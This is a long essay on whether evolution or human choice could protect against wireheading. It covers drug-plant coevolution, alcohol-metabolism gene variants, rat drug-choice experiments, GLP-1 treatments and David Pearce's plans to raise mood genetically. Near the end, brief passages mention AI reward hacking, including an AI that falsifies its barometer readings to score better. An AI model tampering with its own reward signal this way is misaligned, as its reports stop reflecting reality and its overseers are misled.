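Randolph Nesse, a psychiatrist who applies evolutionary theory to medicine, and Kent Berridge thought that pure drugs and direct routes into the body, such as injection, are new in evolution (*Psychoactive drug use in evolutionary perspective*, 1997). Pure drugs bypass the processing that normally links events to emotions and act directly on evolutionarily old brain mechanisms. A drug that feels good therefore gives a false signal that something useful for survival or reproduction has happened. Drugs that block bad feelings can also disable useful defences, though Nesse and Berridge thought that people could often take them safely.

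Sullivan and colleagues reject the claim that drugs are evolutionarily novel. Nicotine, morphine and cocaine come from plants, and in their view plants evolved such chemicals to poison the animals that eat them. The evidence is strongest for nicotine. Tobacco plants engineered to make less of it lost three times as much leaf to animals as ordinary plants did. Sullivan and colleagues use the term "paradox of drug reward" for the puzzle of why a chemical that evolved to deter eating would reward it.

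They argue that human ancestors met these poisons regularly, and cite as evidence the cytochrome P450 family of liver enzymes, which breaks down most drugs and plant toxins. If humans had stopped eating toxic plants, mutations should gradually have ruined these enzymes. But when geneticists sequenced 11 of the genes in 93 people, variation that altered the enzyme was only about a quarter as common as variation that left it unchanged, because selection had been removing the damaging mutations.

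Some local differences also look like adaptation. Many people in Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey have extra working copies of CYP2D6, a gene whose enzyme acts on opiates and amphetamine-like drugs. Opium poppies are native to the region around Turkey, and people in Ethiopia and Arabia chew khat, a plant with a mild stimulant. But the enzyme also turns codeine, one of the chemicals in opium, into morphine, so extra copies would strengthen that part of the drug's effect. This weakens the case for adaptation.

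Hagen, Roulette and Sullivan (2013), in *Explaining Human Recreational Use of ‘pesticides’*, go further and suggest that people evolved to take small, controlled doses of plant poisons. Nicotine kills parasitic worms, and farmers still use it to treat livestock. Smokers given weaker cigarettes change how they smoke, which keeps the nicotine in their blood roughly constant. Hagen and colleagues argue that if nicotine were purely rewarding, fatal overdoses among adult smokers would be common, but they are extremely rare. The theory best explains why people start using drugs and why many use them moderately. Hagen and colleagues set addiction aside and accept that nicotine is new to humans in evolutionary terms.

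Liver enzymes show that human ancestors swallowed poisons, but not that they often swallowed enough of a rewarding drug to neglect food or children, since the same enzymes deal with many plant chemicals that have no effect on mood. Old methods of taking drugs are better evidence. Chewing coca with lime or ash releases the drug from the leaf and lets it be absorbed through the mouth, so it reaches the brain without first passing through the liver. Sullivan and colleagues think humans could have used such methods for more than 100,000 years. They accept that heroin may be new, but treat it as a poor model of drug use in general, because in 2004 about 0.2% of Americans used it regularly while 34% used tobacco. That is a fair point about drug use, but heroin is the better test of the selection argument, which is about extreme rewards.

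Nesse and Berridge predicted that "hundreds of generations of exposure would likely shape resistance" to the appeal of drugs. Alcohol comes closest to meeting that condition. In *Hominids adapted to metabolize ethanol long before human-directed fermentation*, Matthew Carrigan and colleagues (2015) traced one improvement in how the body breaks down alcohol to an ape that lived about ten million years ago and may have eaten fallen fruit. Farming later made much more alcohol available.

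### How acetaldehyde spoils a drink

The liver breaks down alcohol in two steps. Enzymes called alcohol dehydrogenases turn it into acetaldehyde, which is toxic, and a second enzyme, ALDH2, turns the acetaldehyde into harmless acetate. When acetaldehyde builds up, the drinker flushes, feels sick and may have a headache and a racing heart.

Two gene variants that are common in East Asia should both increase acetaldehyde. The fast variant of ADH1B, written ADH1B\*47His or ADH1B\*48His, speeds up the first step, and the slow variant of ALDH2, written ALDH2\*2, slows the second. *The ADH1B Arg47His polymorphism in East Asian populations and expansion of rice* (Peng, Shi and colleagues, 2010) cites measurements in which the fast ADH1B enzyme works up to 100 times as quickly as the older one. In living people, the variant makes far less difference to how quickly alcohol leaves the blood, so it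 is less clear how this variant protects people than how the ALDH2 variant does.

Dawei Li, Hongyu Zhao and Joel Gelernter pooled the available studies of ADH1B in 2011 and of ALDH2 in 2012, and found that a copy of the fast ADH1B variant roughly halves the odds of alcohol dependence and that the slow ALDH2 variant cuts them to about a quarter. People with two copies of the slow ALDH2 variant hardly ever become dependent, because even a small drink makes them ill.

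The protection also depends on how other people drink, since enough social pressure can apparently get people to drink despite the nausea. *Aldehyde dehydrogenase genotypes in Japanese alcoholics* (Susumu Higuchi and colleagues, 1994) reports that the share of Japanese patients with alcoholism who had one slow copy of ALDH2 rose from 2.5% in 1979 to 8% in 1986 and 13% in 1992. Thirteen years is too short for the population's genes to have changed much, so the rise is probably due to a change in drinking habits.

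Neither variant is known to make alcohol less rewarding in the brain. Instead, they add a punishment for drinking, which doesn't protect carriers who take other drugs, such as cocaine or heroin. If selection did produce this defence against wireheading, it did so without making the reward system harder to stimulate.

### Dating the variants

Peng and colleagues tested 2,275 people from 38 populations, mostly in China. The fast ADH1B variant made up 98.5% of the gene copies in Han Chinese sampled from Zhejiang, on the south-eastern coast, but only 14% in Tibetans. Across 14 regions of China, the variant was more common where rice farming started earlier (correlation 0.77). They concluded that rice farming led people to make fermented drinks, which gave carriers of the variant an advantage. Residues on pottery show that people in China were making a fermented rice drink about 9,000 years ago.

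To estimate the variant's age, they used the genetic markers around it. A new mutation appears on a single chromosome, so at first every copy has the same neighbours. In each generation, chromosomes exchange segments, which slowly replaces some of those neighbours. The number of generations since the mutation is

t = ln[(x − y)/(1 − y)] / ln(1 − c),

where x is how often a marker accompanies the mutation today, y is how often the marker occurs on chromosomes without the mutation, and c is the chance per generation of an exchange between the two. For one marker, x was 0.9855, y was 0.3333 and c was about 0.000073. That gives 300 generations, or about 7,500 years at the 25 years per generation that they assumed.

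Markers on one side of the mutation gave an average age of 8,600 years, but those on the other side gave 162,000. Peng and colleagues discarded the older dates because the method works badly where exchanges are rare, and settled on 10,000 to 7,000 years ago. They may be right, as two further markers of a different type gave 5,500 and 9,200 years. But a marker on the other side with almost the same value of c as the one in the example above gives 129,000 years. The match with the origin of rice farming therefore depends heavily on which side's markers are used.

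Later research has found strong evidence of selection but has not settled when it started. *Distinguishing between Selective Sweeps from Standing Variation and from a De Novo* put the probability that chance alone would produce the variant's frequency of 71% among Han Chinese in Beijing at about one in 100 million. It favoured selection on a new mutation over selection on one already circulating, by 78% to 22%. *Exploring the genetic diversity of the Japanese population* reports an estimate that selection on ADH1B began before the Jomon period, when the people of Japan were hunter-gatherers, and that selection on ALDH2 followed about 8,000 years ago. If that estimate is right, rice cannot have started the selection in the ancestors of the Japanese.

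The evidence is clearer for the more recent past. *Genomic analyses of 10,376 individuals in the Westlake BioBank for Chinese (WBBC)* found that selection on ADH1B grew stronger from about 4,000 years ago. DNA from ancient skeletons gives a similar date, and it lets researchers see how common a variant was at the time instead of inferring it from living people. Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, used a method that allows for population mixing and found that selection on ADH1B in East Asia rose distinctly between 100 and 150 generations ago, or roughly 2,800 to 4,200 years ago. *ALDH2 variance in disease and populations* describes rapid change in both variants in Japan during the past 2,000 to 3,000 years, though the method behind that result detects only recent change and cannot show when selection began.

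These dates are compatible if the ADH1B variant is old and selection on it was weak until farming societies had existed for some time. Heavy drinking could then explain why selection later grew stronger, but something else might explain why it began.

### How fast selection could work

The selection coefficient gives the time a resistant variant needs to spread. At a frequency of 1% its odds are 1 to 99, and at 50% they are even, so the odds have to grow 99-fold. Since they multiply by 1 + s each generation, this takes

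t = ln(99) / ln(1 + s) generations.

| Selection coefficient (s) | Generations from 1% to 50% | Years, at 28 per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 462 | 12,900 |
| 0.0161 | 288 | 8,100 |
| 0.05 | 94 | 2,600 |
| 0.1 | 48 | 1,350 |

*Positive selection acts on regulatory genetic variants in populations of European ancestry* compares two of these values, which are estimates for real genes. The estimate of 0.0161 is for the variant that lets many European adults digest milk, a standard example of strong recent selection. The estimate of 0.1 is for variants in Europeans that affect how active the ALDH2 gene is. At least one of those variants also changes a neighbouring gene, SH2B3, that influences immunity, so the selection there may have nothing to do with alcohol.

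Chemists make new drugs much faster than selection spreads a gene variant. *Novel Psychoactive Substances* notes that people have extracted single compounds from plants for centuries but have made wholly new drugs only in recent decades. The European Union Drugs Agency's *European Drug Report 2025* counted 88 new synthetic opioids on the European market between 2009 and 2024. At that rate, about 150 would appear in one human generation, while a variant with a selection coefficient of 0.05 would rise in frequency from 1% to 1.05%.

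A mutation that dulled the brain's opioid receptors would protect against many of these drugs at once. But the body's own opioids relieve pain through the same receptors, and a person who felt more pain and less pleasure might well have fewer children. Blocking the breakdown of acetaldehyde, which protects against alcohol, does less harm to someone who does not drink, but no similar defence exists for fentanyl.

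### Does addiction cost people children?

Tomasik assumes that addicts leave fewer descendants but gives no figures. The best evidence comes from Sweden, where Robert Power and colleagues used national registers covering 2.3 million people for *Fecundity of Patients With Schizophrenia, Autism, Bipolar Disorder, Depression, Anorexia Nervosa, or Substance Abuse vs Their Unaffected Siblings* (2013). People diagnosed with substance abuse had fewer children than the general population, and the shortfall was larger for men than for women.

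In Sweden, the unaffected siblings of people with addictions had slightly more children than average. Siblings share many genes, so if genes that make some people addicts make others sociable or bold, and these people have larger families, their extra children partly offset the addicts' having fewer. The siblings' gain is small, though, and could also come from upbringing. Sweden's contraception and welfare also make it a poor guide to a farming village 4,000 years ago, where the families of heavy drinkers may have fared much worse.

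The timing of deaths further weakens selection against addiction. Cirrhosis usually kills people after they have had their children, and overdose death rates in the United States are highest between the ages of 35 and 44. Early addiction has a larger effect on selection, and people who start using a drug young are more likely to become addicted and do so faster (Stanford Medicine, 2025). Selection can act on addiction because it is partly inherited. Twin studies attribute about half of the variation in alcoholism to genes, and Keith Humphreys, an addiction researcher quoted by Stanford Medicine, thinks that asking whether someone's parents were addicted is more informative than any genetic test.

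By a rough calculation, the ADH1B variant needed a selection coefficient (s) of about 0.015 to 0.022 to rise from 1% to 71% in the 7,000 to 10,000 years that Peng and colleagues propose. Starting from one copy in 10,000, which is more realistic for a new mutation, it needed about 0.03 to 0.04. If 10% of people without the variant became dependent on alcohol, the variant halved that share, and dependence reduced a person's number of children by a fifth, the variant's advantage would be 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.01. Dependence would have to be more common or more damaging than that to explain the variant's rise on its own.

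*Recent Selection on a Class I ADH Locus Distinguishes Southwest Asian Populations* found that selection had favoured the East Asian ADH1B variant separately in south-west Asia, including among the ancestors of Ashkenazi Jews. The variant protects against alcoholism today, but according to the paper that is unlikely to be why it spread. Colbran and colleagues also found selection at ADH1B in Europe, where the East Asian variant is rare, but could not tell whether it favoured the same trait.

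One alternative explanation is that acetaldehyde in the blood helps fight parasites, which may have been common among people who worked in flooded rice fields. Another is protection against tuberculosis, which some evidence suggests people with the slow ALDH2 variant resist better. If either is right, the variants spread because they protected against infection, and the dislike of alcohol is a side effect. Alcohol could also have contributed to selection for the variants through accidents, violence and damage to unborn children, none of which requires addiction.

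The genes that make alcohol unpleasant are the best human candidate for selection against a chemical reward, but the case remains uncertain. Although these genes have been selected for and protect against alcoholism, nobody has shown that they were selected because of that protection.

### Sweet water against cocaine

The selection argument is easier to make if any animal with access to a drug will succumb to it. Michael Bozarth and Roy Wise's *Toxicity associated with long-term intravenous heroin and cocaine self-administration in the rat* (1985) describes a famous experiment that seems to show this. The rats could inject themselves without limit, though they had little else to do. Within 30 days, 90% of the rats on cocaine and 36% of those on heroin were dead. Valenstein and Beer's rat survived 20 days of unlimited brain stimulation, so in this respect the drugs were more dangerous than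 the electrode.

Lenoir and colleagues (2007), in *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, let rats choose between a lever that delivered cocaine into a vein and one that delivered water sweetened with saccharin. Virtually all preferred the sweet water. Saccharin has no calories, so it is itself a kind of false reward, but the rats showed the same preference for real sugar.

Lenoir and colleagues tested whether the rats chose saccharin only because the cocaine dose was too low or because they had not had time to become addicted. The rats still preferred saccharin at higher doses and after a history of escalating cocaine use, which researchers treat as a hallmark of addiction. Some rats that had started with a strong preference for cocaine later switched to saccharin, and they kept choosing it when it required more lever presses.

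*Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* measured how strongly rats preferred sweet water to cocaine. Eleven rats could get cocaine for two presses, while the number of presses required for sweet water rose in steps from two to 32. The number at which a rat chose both equally often showed how much more it valued the sweet water. The same paper reviewed five years of similar experiments and found that just under 15% of the rats with the heaviest past use still preferred cocaine.

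Social contact has a similar effect. In *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models*, Marco Venniro and colleagues (2018) let rats choose between a drug and a door that opened onto another rat. The rats, including those that had met the experimenters' criteria for addiction, overwhelmingly chose the other rat over methamphetamine or heroin. This preference weakened when the experimenters delayed the door's opening or shocked the rats for choosing it. Alternatives to drugs offer less protection when they are delayed or unpleasant to obtain, as they are for many people with addictions.

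In other experiments, animals showed a stronger preference for drugs. Thomas Aigner and Robert Balster (1978), in *Choice behavior in rhesus monkeys*, offered monkeys either cocaine or food every 15 minutes for eight days. The monkeys chose cocaine almost every time and lost weight. Youna Vandaele and colleagues (2016), in *Choosing Under the Influence*, found that rats shifted towards cocaine when the choices came so close together that the last dose was still acting. Lenoir's rats had longer gaps between doses, so sober rats may usually choose a good alternative over cocaine while intoxicated rats may not. The review *Sugar addiction* reports that rats also appear less motivated to work for sugar than for cocaine or heroin in several other kinds of test.

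Most people who try a drug do not become dependent on it. James Anthony, Lynn Warner and Ronald Kessler reported survey data from Americans in *Comparative epidemiology of dependence on tobacco, alcohol, controlled substances, and inhalants* (1994). Among those who had tried each drug even once, about 32% had become dependent on tobacco at some point, compared with 23% for heroin, 17% for cocaine and 15% for alcohol. The figures predate the spread of illicit fentanyl.

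Heavy drug use is not always permanent. The sociologist Lee Robins followed American soldiers who had become addicted to heroin in Vietnam, where it was cheap and pure. Only about 5% of them became addicted again in their first year home. They had left behind the war, the supply and the friends they used it with, and the study can't separate the effects of these changes. But its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that enough exposure makes anyone permanently addicted.

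This resilience weakens selection because, if most people with access to a drug carry on with their lives, a gene that prevents addiction helps only the minority who would otherwise become addicted. It also suggests that other rewards prevent much wireheading without any inherited resistance to the drug, which partly supports Tomasik's guess that wireheading would be fairly rare even without selection.

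### Designed defences, from disulfiram to GLP-1

A drug can copy a genetic defence without waiting for the gene to spread. Disulfiram, which doctors have prescribed for alcoholism since the middle of the twentieth century, blocks ALDH2 and makes drinkers ill in much the same way as the slow variant does. Unlike people with the variant, patients who want to drink can avoid this effect by stopping the pills.

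Newer candidate drugs act on appetite instead of making alcohol unpleasant. GLP-1 is a hormone that the gut releases after a meal, and drugs that imitate it, such as semaglutide, treat diabetes and obesity. Some patients who took them for those conditions said they had also lost interest in alcohol. The brain has GLP-1 receptors, including in the reward system, and these drugs reduce alcohol drinking in animals.

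*Searching for New Pharmacological Treatments of Alcohol Use Disorder (AUD)* counts three randomised trials with published results on drinking. The first tested weekly injections of exenatide, an older drug of this kind, on 127 people who wanted treatment for alcohol problems. Only 58 completed the 26 weeks. In brain scans, pictures of alcohol excited the reward system less in people on exenatide than in those on placebo, but the exenatide group did not have significantly fewer heavy drinking days. The drug reduced heavy drinking only in obese patients, and in the thinnest group it seemed to make heavy drinking more frequent. Another review, *GLP‐1 at the Metabolic–Cognitive Interface*, overstates this result by reporting that exenatide reduced heavy drinking, particularly in obese patients.

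Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025), in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, had better results with low doses of semaglutide. They gave 48 people either the drug or a placebo for nine weeks and then let them drink in a laboratory, where those on semaglutide drank less. At home, the semaglutide group had fewer drinks on the days they drank and felt less craving, but they did not drink on fewer days. None of the participants had been seeking treatment, so the trial shows little about people with severe addictions.

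The third trial tested dulaglutide as an aid to quitting smoking. It did not help smokers quit, but those on the drug drank about 29% less alcohol than those on placebo. This is some evidence against the idea that GLP-1 drugs reduce reward in general, since nicotine also acts through dopamine. The drugs may have a more specific effect on things that people swallow.

The same review lists nine registered trials of semaglutide for alcohol problems, and *GLP‐1 Receptor Agonists for Treating Alcohol Use Disorder* reports that one of them, which gave the drug as a pill to 135 participants, has finished. Until larger trials have results, the evidence supports a modest effect on how much some people drink, but does not show that these drugs cure addiction. Trials for opioids and cocaine are at an even earlier stage.

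A weekly injection has one advantage over a daily pill, which is that someone who takes it while calm cannot undo it when a craving comes days later. The woman who asked her family to keep her stimulator from her wanted the same kind of protection, but she could get the device back within hours. With semaglutide, the patient is committed for about a week and then has to decide again.

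## Raising mood by changing genes

David Pearce treats drugs and electrodes as stopgaps because a genetic change made before birth lasts for life, while a drug wears off. *The Hedonistic Imperative* (Pearce, 1995) predicted that genetic engineering and nanotechnology would remove all unpleasant experience from the living world over about a thousand years. Pearce later added replies to objections, several of which deal with selection.

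Most people drift back towards their usual level of mood some time after a wedding or a lost job. This level, called the hedonic set point, is partly heritable. Genetic engineers could in principle fix a person's pleasure at its maximum, so that no event could change it, but Pearce classes this with wireheading. He recommends raising the set point while leaving mood free to rise and fall around it, which he calls "gradients of bliss". In *The Reproductive Revolution* (2008), a talk he gave in Zagreb and published through his own organisation, BLTC, he predicts that our descendants' worst moments will feel better than our best.

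### Why mood has to vary

Three imaginary agents show the difference. The numbers are their moods after three events.

| Event | Ordinary agent | Raised agent | Fixed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eats a good meal | +5 | +15 | +15 |
| Sits still | 0 | +10 | +15 |
| Leaves a hand on a hot stove | −5 | +5 | +15 |

The ordinary agent moves its hand because being burned is 5 points worse than sitting still. The raised agent has the same 5-point difference, so it moves its hand too, even though it feels as good while being burned as the ordinary agent does while eating dinner. The fixed agent has no reason to move its hand, eat, or do anything else.

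The same holds for agents that plan ahead. If every reward rises by 10, the discounted sum that such an agent maximises rises by 10/(1 − γ) for every plan of unlimited length. With γ at 0.9, each plan gains 100 points, so the best plan stays the same. An agent that learns from the gap between received and expected reward can also keep learning, because it will come to expect 10 points more and the gaps will be as large as before. The fixed agent, which always gets +15, soon expects that reward and learns nothing further.

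Pearce makes the same point without the arithmetic. He argues that an organism can respond to danger if it registers changes that matter to it, and that the contrast between "wonderful" and "not-quite-as-wonderful" is enough. Similarly, he says, people with chronic pain can still be guided by differences between worse and milder pain. He also observes that the happiest people tend to be highly motivated and depressed people usually are not.

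Raising the set point can still change an agent's choices when those choices affect how long it lives. Suppose an agent can have a mood of +1 a day for ten days, or take a gamble that gives it an 80% chance of +3 a day for ten days and otherwise kills it at once. If death counts as zero, playing safe is worth 10 and the gamble is worth 24, so the ordinary agent gambles. With 10 points added to each day, playing safe is worth 110 and the gamble 104, so the raised agent declines. A happier agent of this kind takes better care of itself, but in species that have to risk their lives to mate, the more careful animals may leave fewer young.

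Brains may also be unable to shift the whole scale. Nerve cells can fire only so fast, and if the raised range comes close to that limit, the difference between a meal and a burn might shrink from 10 points to 2 and become easy to miss. Pearce also admits that some acts of judgement might need real unpleasantness rather than just a dip in pleasure. If so, abolishing suffering would deprive people of something they value.

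### Who would have the happy children?

Pearce's first claim about selection is that wireheads will die out. He had argued that they would not want to raise wirehead children, and in his replies he extends this to people born with constant euphoria, who would have no drive to act, learn or look after a child. He limits the claim to the time before people cure ageing, since a population that does not die can persist without children. The claim is convincing for the fixed agent as long as it has to look after itself, but it does not apply to the raised agent.

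His second claim is that parents who can choose their children's genes will choose genes for happiness. He asks people to imagine setting a future child's temperament on a ten-point scale. In what he calls "a few straw polls", most people chose 8 or 9 when pressed, and a surprising number chose 10. He adds that cheerful children are more fun to raise. He expects the first choices to be modest and later ones bolder, because each generation would see the previous generation's enhancements as ordinary health.

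Natural selection would remove a high mood that made animals neglect their young. In Pearce's thought experiment, parents do the selecting instead, and they select for high mood itself, so a strong reward signal improves an embryo's chances however it affects behaviour. A parent who looked only at average mood would even prefer the fixed agent, with its constant +15, to the raised agent. But parents also want other things, such as a child who notices a hot stove, and this would stop them from choosing wirehead children.

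In *Objections*, Pearce imagines a critic who says that "pushy" parents will choose looks, intelligence and competitive drive over happiness. He replies that even a parent who cares no more about a child's happiness than about eye colour would pick the happier option, because anxious and depressed children compete badly. He grants that such parents may prefer restless exuberance to serenity. The reply works if drive and happiness go together, or at least do not conflict. If some genes increase drive by making people dissatisfied, ambitious parents will choose those genes, and Pearce offers no evidence about how common they are. However, pushy parents are a safeguard against wireheading, because a child fixed at maximum pleasure would never practise the skills they want the child to have.

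Another critic says that selection will never end. In *Objections* Pearce agrees that it will last as long as ageing and death do, but he expects parents to pick gene variants for their likely effects instead of leaving them to chance. He infers that the genes behind suffering will vanish, because the unpleasant feel of suffering is not useful in itself. This does not follow, since a feature can persist because it comes with something useful, or because nobody knows which genes to remove. Parents who choose their children's genes also do not choose how many descendants those children will have, so natural selection would continue alongside parental choice and could favour genes that parents reject.

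The objection best grounded in biology is that happiness is not evolutionarily stable. A trait is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone has it, rare individuals without it cannot out-reproduce the rest. Pearce answers that reproduction depends on how people behave, not how they feel, so an animal with a raised set point could reproduce as successfully as one without. He is less sure about the kindness he also hopes for, but suggests that parents might select for it and that even selfish people would have reason to want contented neighbours. He describes all this as "scenario-spinning, not true game-theoretic modelling".

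The arithmetic of the three agents partly supports his answer. If the raised agent behaves exactly like the ordinary one, its selective advantage is zero, so natural selection would neither remove happiness nor spread it.

Pearce's own account of the past makes this harder to accept. In the 1999 version of *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering*, he writes that cheerful, unworried animals were usually eaten by predators on the savannah or left fewer young than their rivals. If a higher set point leaves behaviour unchanged, those animals should have done as well as their rivals, and if it changed their behaviour for the worse, it might do so again. Pearce could reply that the animals were eaten because they lacked fear, not because they lacked misery, and that evolution never happened to produce an animal with its whole mood scale shifted upwards. That is possible, but it would mean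 that nature offers no example of what he wants to build.

Pearce concedes most to the objection that many people will go on having children in the ordinary way, out of faith, habit or carelessness. In *Objections* he says this is probably correct and that suffering will continue for as long as they do. But he expects that within perhaps 100 to 500 years, medicine will end ageing, the planet will fill up, and governments will have to control all reproduction. New people would then be rare and carefully planned, and planners would hardly choose to make them miserable.

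He acknowledges that even if medicine ends ageing, controlling births need not lead anyone to design happier people. In the talk that BLTC published, he also notes that if most citizens gave up having children, any inherited tendency to cheat would spread quickly. He suggests that biotechnology could weaken the wish for children, but the people most inclined to cheat would be the least likely to accept the treatment. His prediction that genes for happiness will prevail therefore depends on state control of reproduction, which he dislikes and which would have to last for centuries.

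### A woman who felt little pain or fear

The closest thing to a natural test of Pearce's idea is the case of Jo Cameron, a retired teacher from the Scottish Highlands. At 66 she needed no painkillers after a hand operation that is normally very painful afterwards, and her anaesthetist referred her to pain geneticists. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide concentrations and pain insensitivity* (Abdella Habib and colleagues, 2019) reports that she had gone through life with little pain or anxiety, and had not panicked even in a recent road accident.

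The explanation involves anandamide, a chemical the body makes that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. An enzyme called FAAH breaks it down. Cameron carries a common variant that makes this enzyme less active, and she also lacks a short stretch of DNA beside the FAAH gene. The missing stretch includes part of a second gene, which Habib and colleagues named FAAH-OUT. Her blood contained more anandamide than that of people who carried only the common variant.

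FAAH-OUT makes no protein, so it was unclear why losing part of it would matter. In *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity* (2023), Hajar Mikaeili and colleagues found that FAAH-OUT helps keep the FAAH gene switched on. Cameron's deletion removes a piece of DNA that boosts FAAH and also leads cells to attach chemical tags that silence the gene. In cells grown from her tissue, over a thousand other genes were either more active or less active than usual, including some involved in mood and wound healing.

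Cameron's case seems to show that a person can be calm and cheerful for seven decades without the brain cancelling the effect. She also worked and raised two children, so her genes did not make her a wirehead in Pearce's sense. But she has often cut and burned herself without noticing, and sometimes realized her skin was burning only when she smelled it. Her arthritic hip did not hurt, and the joint had badly degenerated by the time doctors found the arthritis. Habib and colleagues also reported memory lapses, such as losing words in mid-sentence.

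In terms of the three agents, Cameron's scale lacks part of its lower end rather than simply being 10 points higher. The burn that should have taken her from 0 to −5 left her near 0, and she had to rely on smell to notice it. She has managed well in a country with surgeons, smoke alarms and antiseptic, but a forager with the same genes might not have.

A more extreme condition removes pain altogether. In *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (2006), James Cox, who later worked on Cameron's case, and colleagues studied families in northern Pakistan in which some members had this condition. The case that led them there was a boy who pushed knives through his arms and walked on hot coals as street theatre. He died before his fourteenth birthday after jumping from a roof. Pearce knows of such conditions and accepts that simply deleting pain is dangerous. In the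 long run, he would either shift the whole scale or use implants to detect damage.

Cameron is only one person, and her good mood may not come from anandamide alone. Drug companies have tried to copy her chemistry by blocking FAAH. In a trial by Huggins and colleagues (2012), one such drug cut the enzyme's activity by more than 96% but did not relieve patients' knee pain. A drug taken in adulthood may not reproduce the effects of a chemistry she has had since before birth, or some of the thousand other genes may matter more.

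Pearce has often placed his hopes in dopamine, which he expects to make people both happy and energetic. The mutant mice of Peciña and colleagues provide a test of this, since their dopamine was high from birth. They had only a tenth of the usual amount of the transporter that cocaine blocks, and about 70% more dopamine between their nerve cells. They ate and drank more than ordinary mice, and in a runway they learned in fewer trials, stopped less often and were harder to distract. The permanent genetic change made them want sweet rewards more without turning them into wireheads, but it did not make them like those rewards more. Raising dopamine in children might similarly make them more driven without making them happier.

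### How far embryo selection could raise mood

Pearce argues for genetic change partly by ruling out everything else. Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* quotes him as saying that people would suffer even in a recreated Garden of Eden, because no improvement in their surroundings can permanently move their set point. *The Hedonic Treadmill and Set-Point Theory in David Pearce’s Abolitionist Project* replies that he merges the idea that people adapt to events with the idea that genes determine the level to which they return. He needs a set point that social reform cannot shift but genetic engineering can.

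These demands are compatible in principle, just as a thermostat can hold a room at the same temperature when someone opens a window and still have a dial for changing it. But the evidence that the set point is so firm is open to question. In *Unemployment Alters the Set Point for Life Satisfaction*, Richard Lucas and colleagues (2004) followed more than 24,000 people in Germany for up to 15 years. Those who lost their jobs became less satisfied and, on average, did not fully recover even after they found work again. If bad events can lower the set point for years, preventing them is another way to keep it from falling.

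Meike Bartels (2015) pooled twin studies of wellbeing and found that genetic differences accounted for about 36% of the variation between people. Pearce's argument depends on an older and more famous estimate by David Lykken and Auke Tellegen (1996), which was near 80% but covered only the part of wellbeing that stays stable over years.

Researchers can know that genes affect mood without knowing which ones do. In his 2008 talk, Pearce used the serotonin transporter gene as his example. He said that after three or more bad events in five years, 80% of people with two short copies of it become depressed, compared with 30% of people with the long version. Richard Border and colleagues (2019) tested this gene and 17 others often studied in depression research, using samples of up to 443,264 people. They found that these genes predicted depression no better than genes picked at random, so a parent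 who had chosen an embryo based on Pearce's example would have gained nothing.

Researchers add up the tiny effects of many genetic variants into a polygenic score. Aysu Okbay and colleagues (2016) studied 298,420 people and found three places in the genome with a clear link to wellbeing. Their score predicted slightly under 1% of the variation between people. Bart Baselmans and colleagues (2019) combined wellbeing with related traits such as depression and neuroticism, and found 304 separate signals. Scores for wellbeing still predict far less of the variation between people than scores for height do.

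The likely benefit of choosing the embryo with the highest score is easy to estimate. Embryos from the same parents share much of their DNA, so their scores vary less than those of strangers. On average, the best embryo exceeds its siblings' mean by

gain = (r ÷ √2) × e

standard deviations of the trait. Here r is the correlation between the score and the trait, and e is the average of the highest of n random draws from a normal distribution, which is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten.

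| Variation the score predicts | r | Gain, best of 5 | Gain, best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, roughly today's scores | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 5% | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 36%, every genetic difference | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.65 |

Using today's genetic scores to choose among five embryos would raise a child's expected wellbeing from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. The true gain is probably smaller, because part of what a score predicts reflects differences between families, which don't help in choosing between siblings. A perfectly accurate score would raise the child to about the 69th percentile, which is a worthwhile gain but not bliss. Embryo selection can only choose among combinations of variants that the parents already carry.

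Parents who also select for other traits gain less happiness for their children. Suppose they rank embryos by two unrelated scores and give drive three times the weight of happiness. The gain in happiness falls to about 32% of its full size, or 0.03 standard deviations for the best of five. Few parents could notice such a difference in a child, and most don't use IVF, which accounts for about one in 40 births in the United States. If all the families who do use it chose the best of five embryos by mood alone, the generation's average wellbeing would rise by 0.002 standard deviations. Ordinary reproduction is therefore already a serious obstacle to Pearce's prediction, before any competition between happy and unhappy populations.

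In June 2025 the American company Nucleus Genomics began selling IVF patients a comparison of up to 20 embryos, with scores for diseases and for traits that include intelligence. The same DNA data could also be used to calculate a score for wellbeing. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics advised in 2024 that embryo scores were not ready for use in clinics. The first child whose parents used such a score was born in 2020, so as of 2026 no one can check a prediction about adult mood.

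Gene editing could in principle go further, because it can introduce variants that neither parent has. But hundreds of variants each have a tiny effect on mood, so an editor would have to change many of them, and most have other effects that nobody has mapped. Rare variants such as Cameron's each have a much larger effect, but they also leave carriers with burns they don't notice.

### Whether this is wireheading

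Some writers would call the descendants Pearce describes wireheads. *Wireheading Done Right* uses the word for any beings who have changed their reward architecture to be happy all the time. In 1999, Pearce wrote of worldwide wireheading and its "pharmacological and/or genetic counterparts", but only to explain why people recoil from the idea.

If wireheading means raising one's own reward by acting on the signal or its source, whether changing genes to raise mood counts depends on who makes the change. An adult who took a gene therapy to feel 10 points better about everything would be wireheading, even if the therapy left every choice the same. Similarly, if Armstrong's weather AI set all the barometers 10 units too high, they would still respond to changes in pressure, but Armstrong would still call it wireheading because the AI would get a better reading without changing the air. A child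 born with a raised set point is not wireheading. The parents chose the child's reward function, as a programmer chooses an agent's, and the child's mood still rises and falls with what it does.

In the selection argument, an agent is at a disadvantage when its reward no longer depends on events. The fixed agent's reward has lost that dependence completely. The raised agent's reward still depends on events, so there is no more reason to expect selection to remove it than to remove the ordinary one. On this point, Pearce is right to distinguish his plan from the rat with the lever.

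The 2026 version of *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering* adds a reply to people who compare Pearce's plan to reward hacking by AI. The essay carries Pearce's name, but Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, appears to have written it after a one-line request to update the original. Pearce published it on his own website, so it is fair to assume he accepts the argument, but that does not establish its claims about the brain. For example, it describes the lever-pressing rat as "urgently miserable", but experiments on wanting and liking do not show this.

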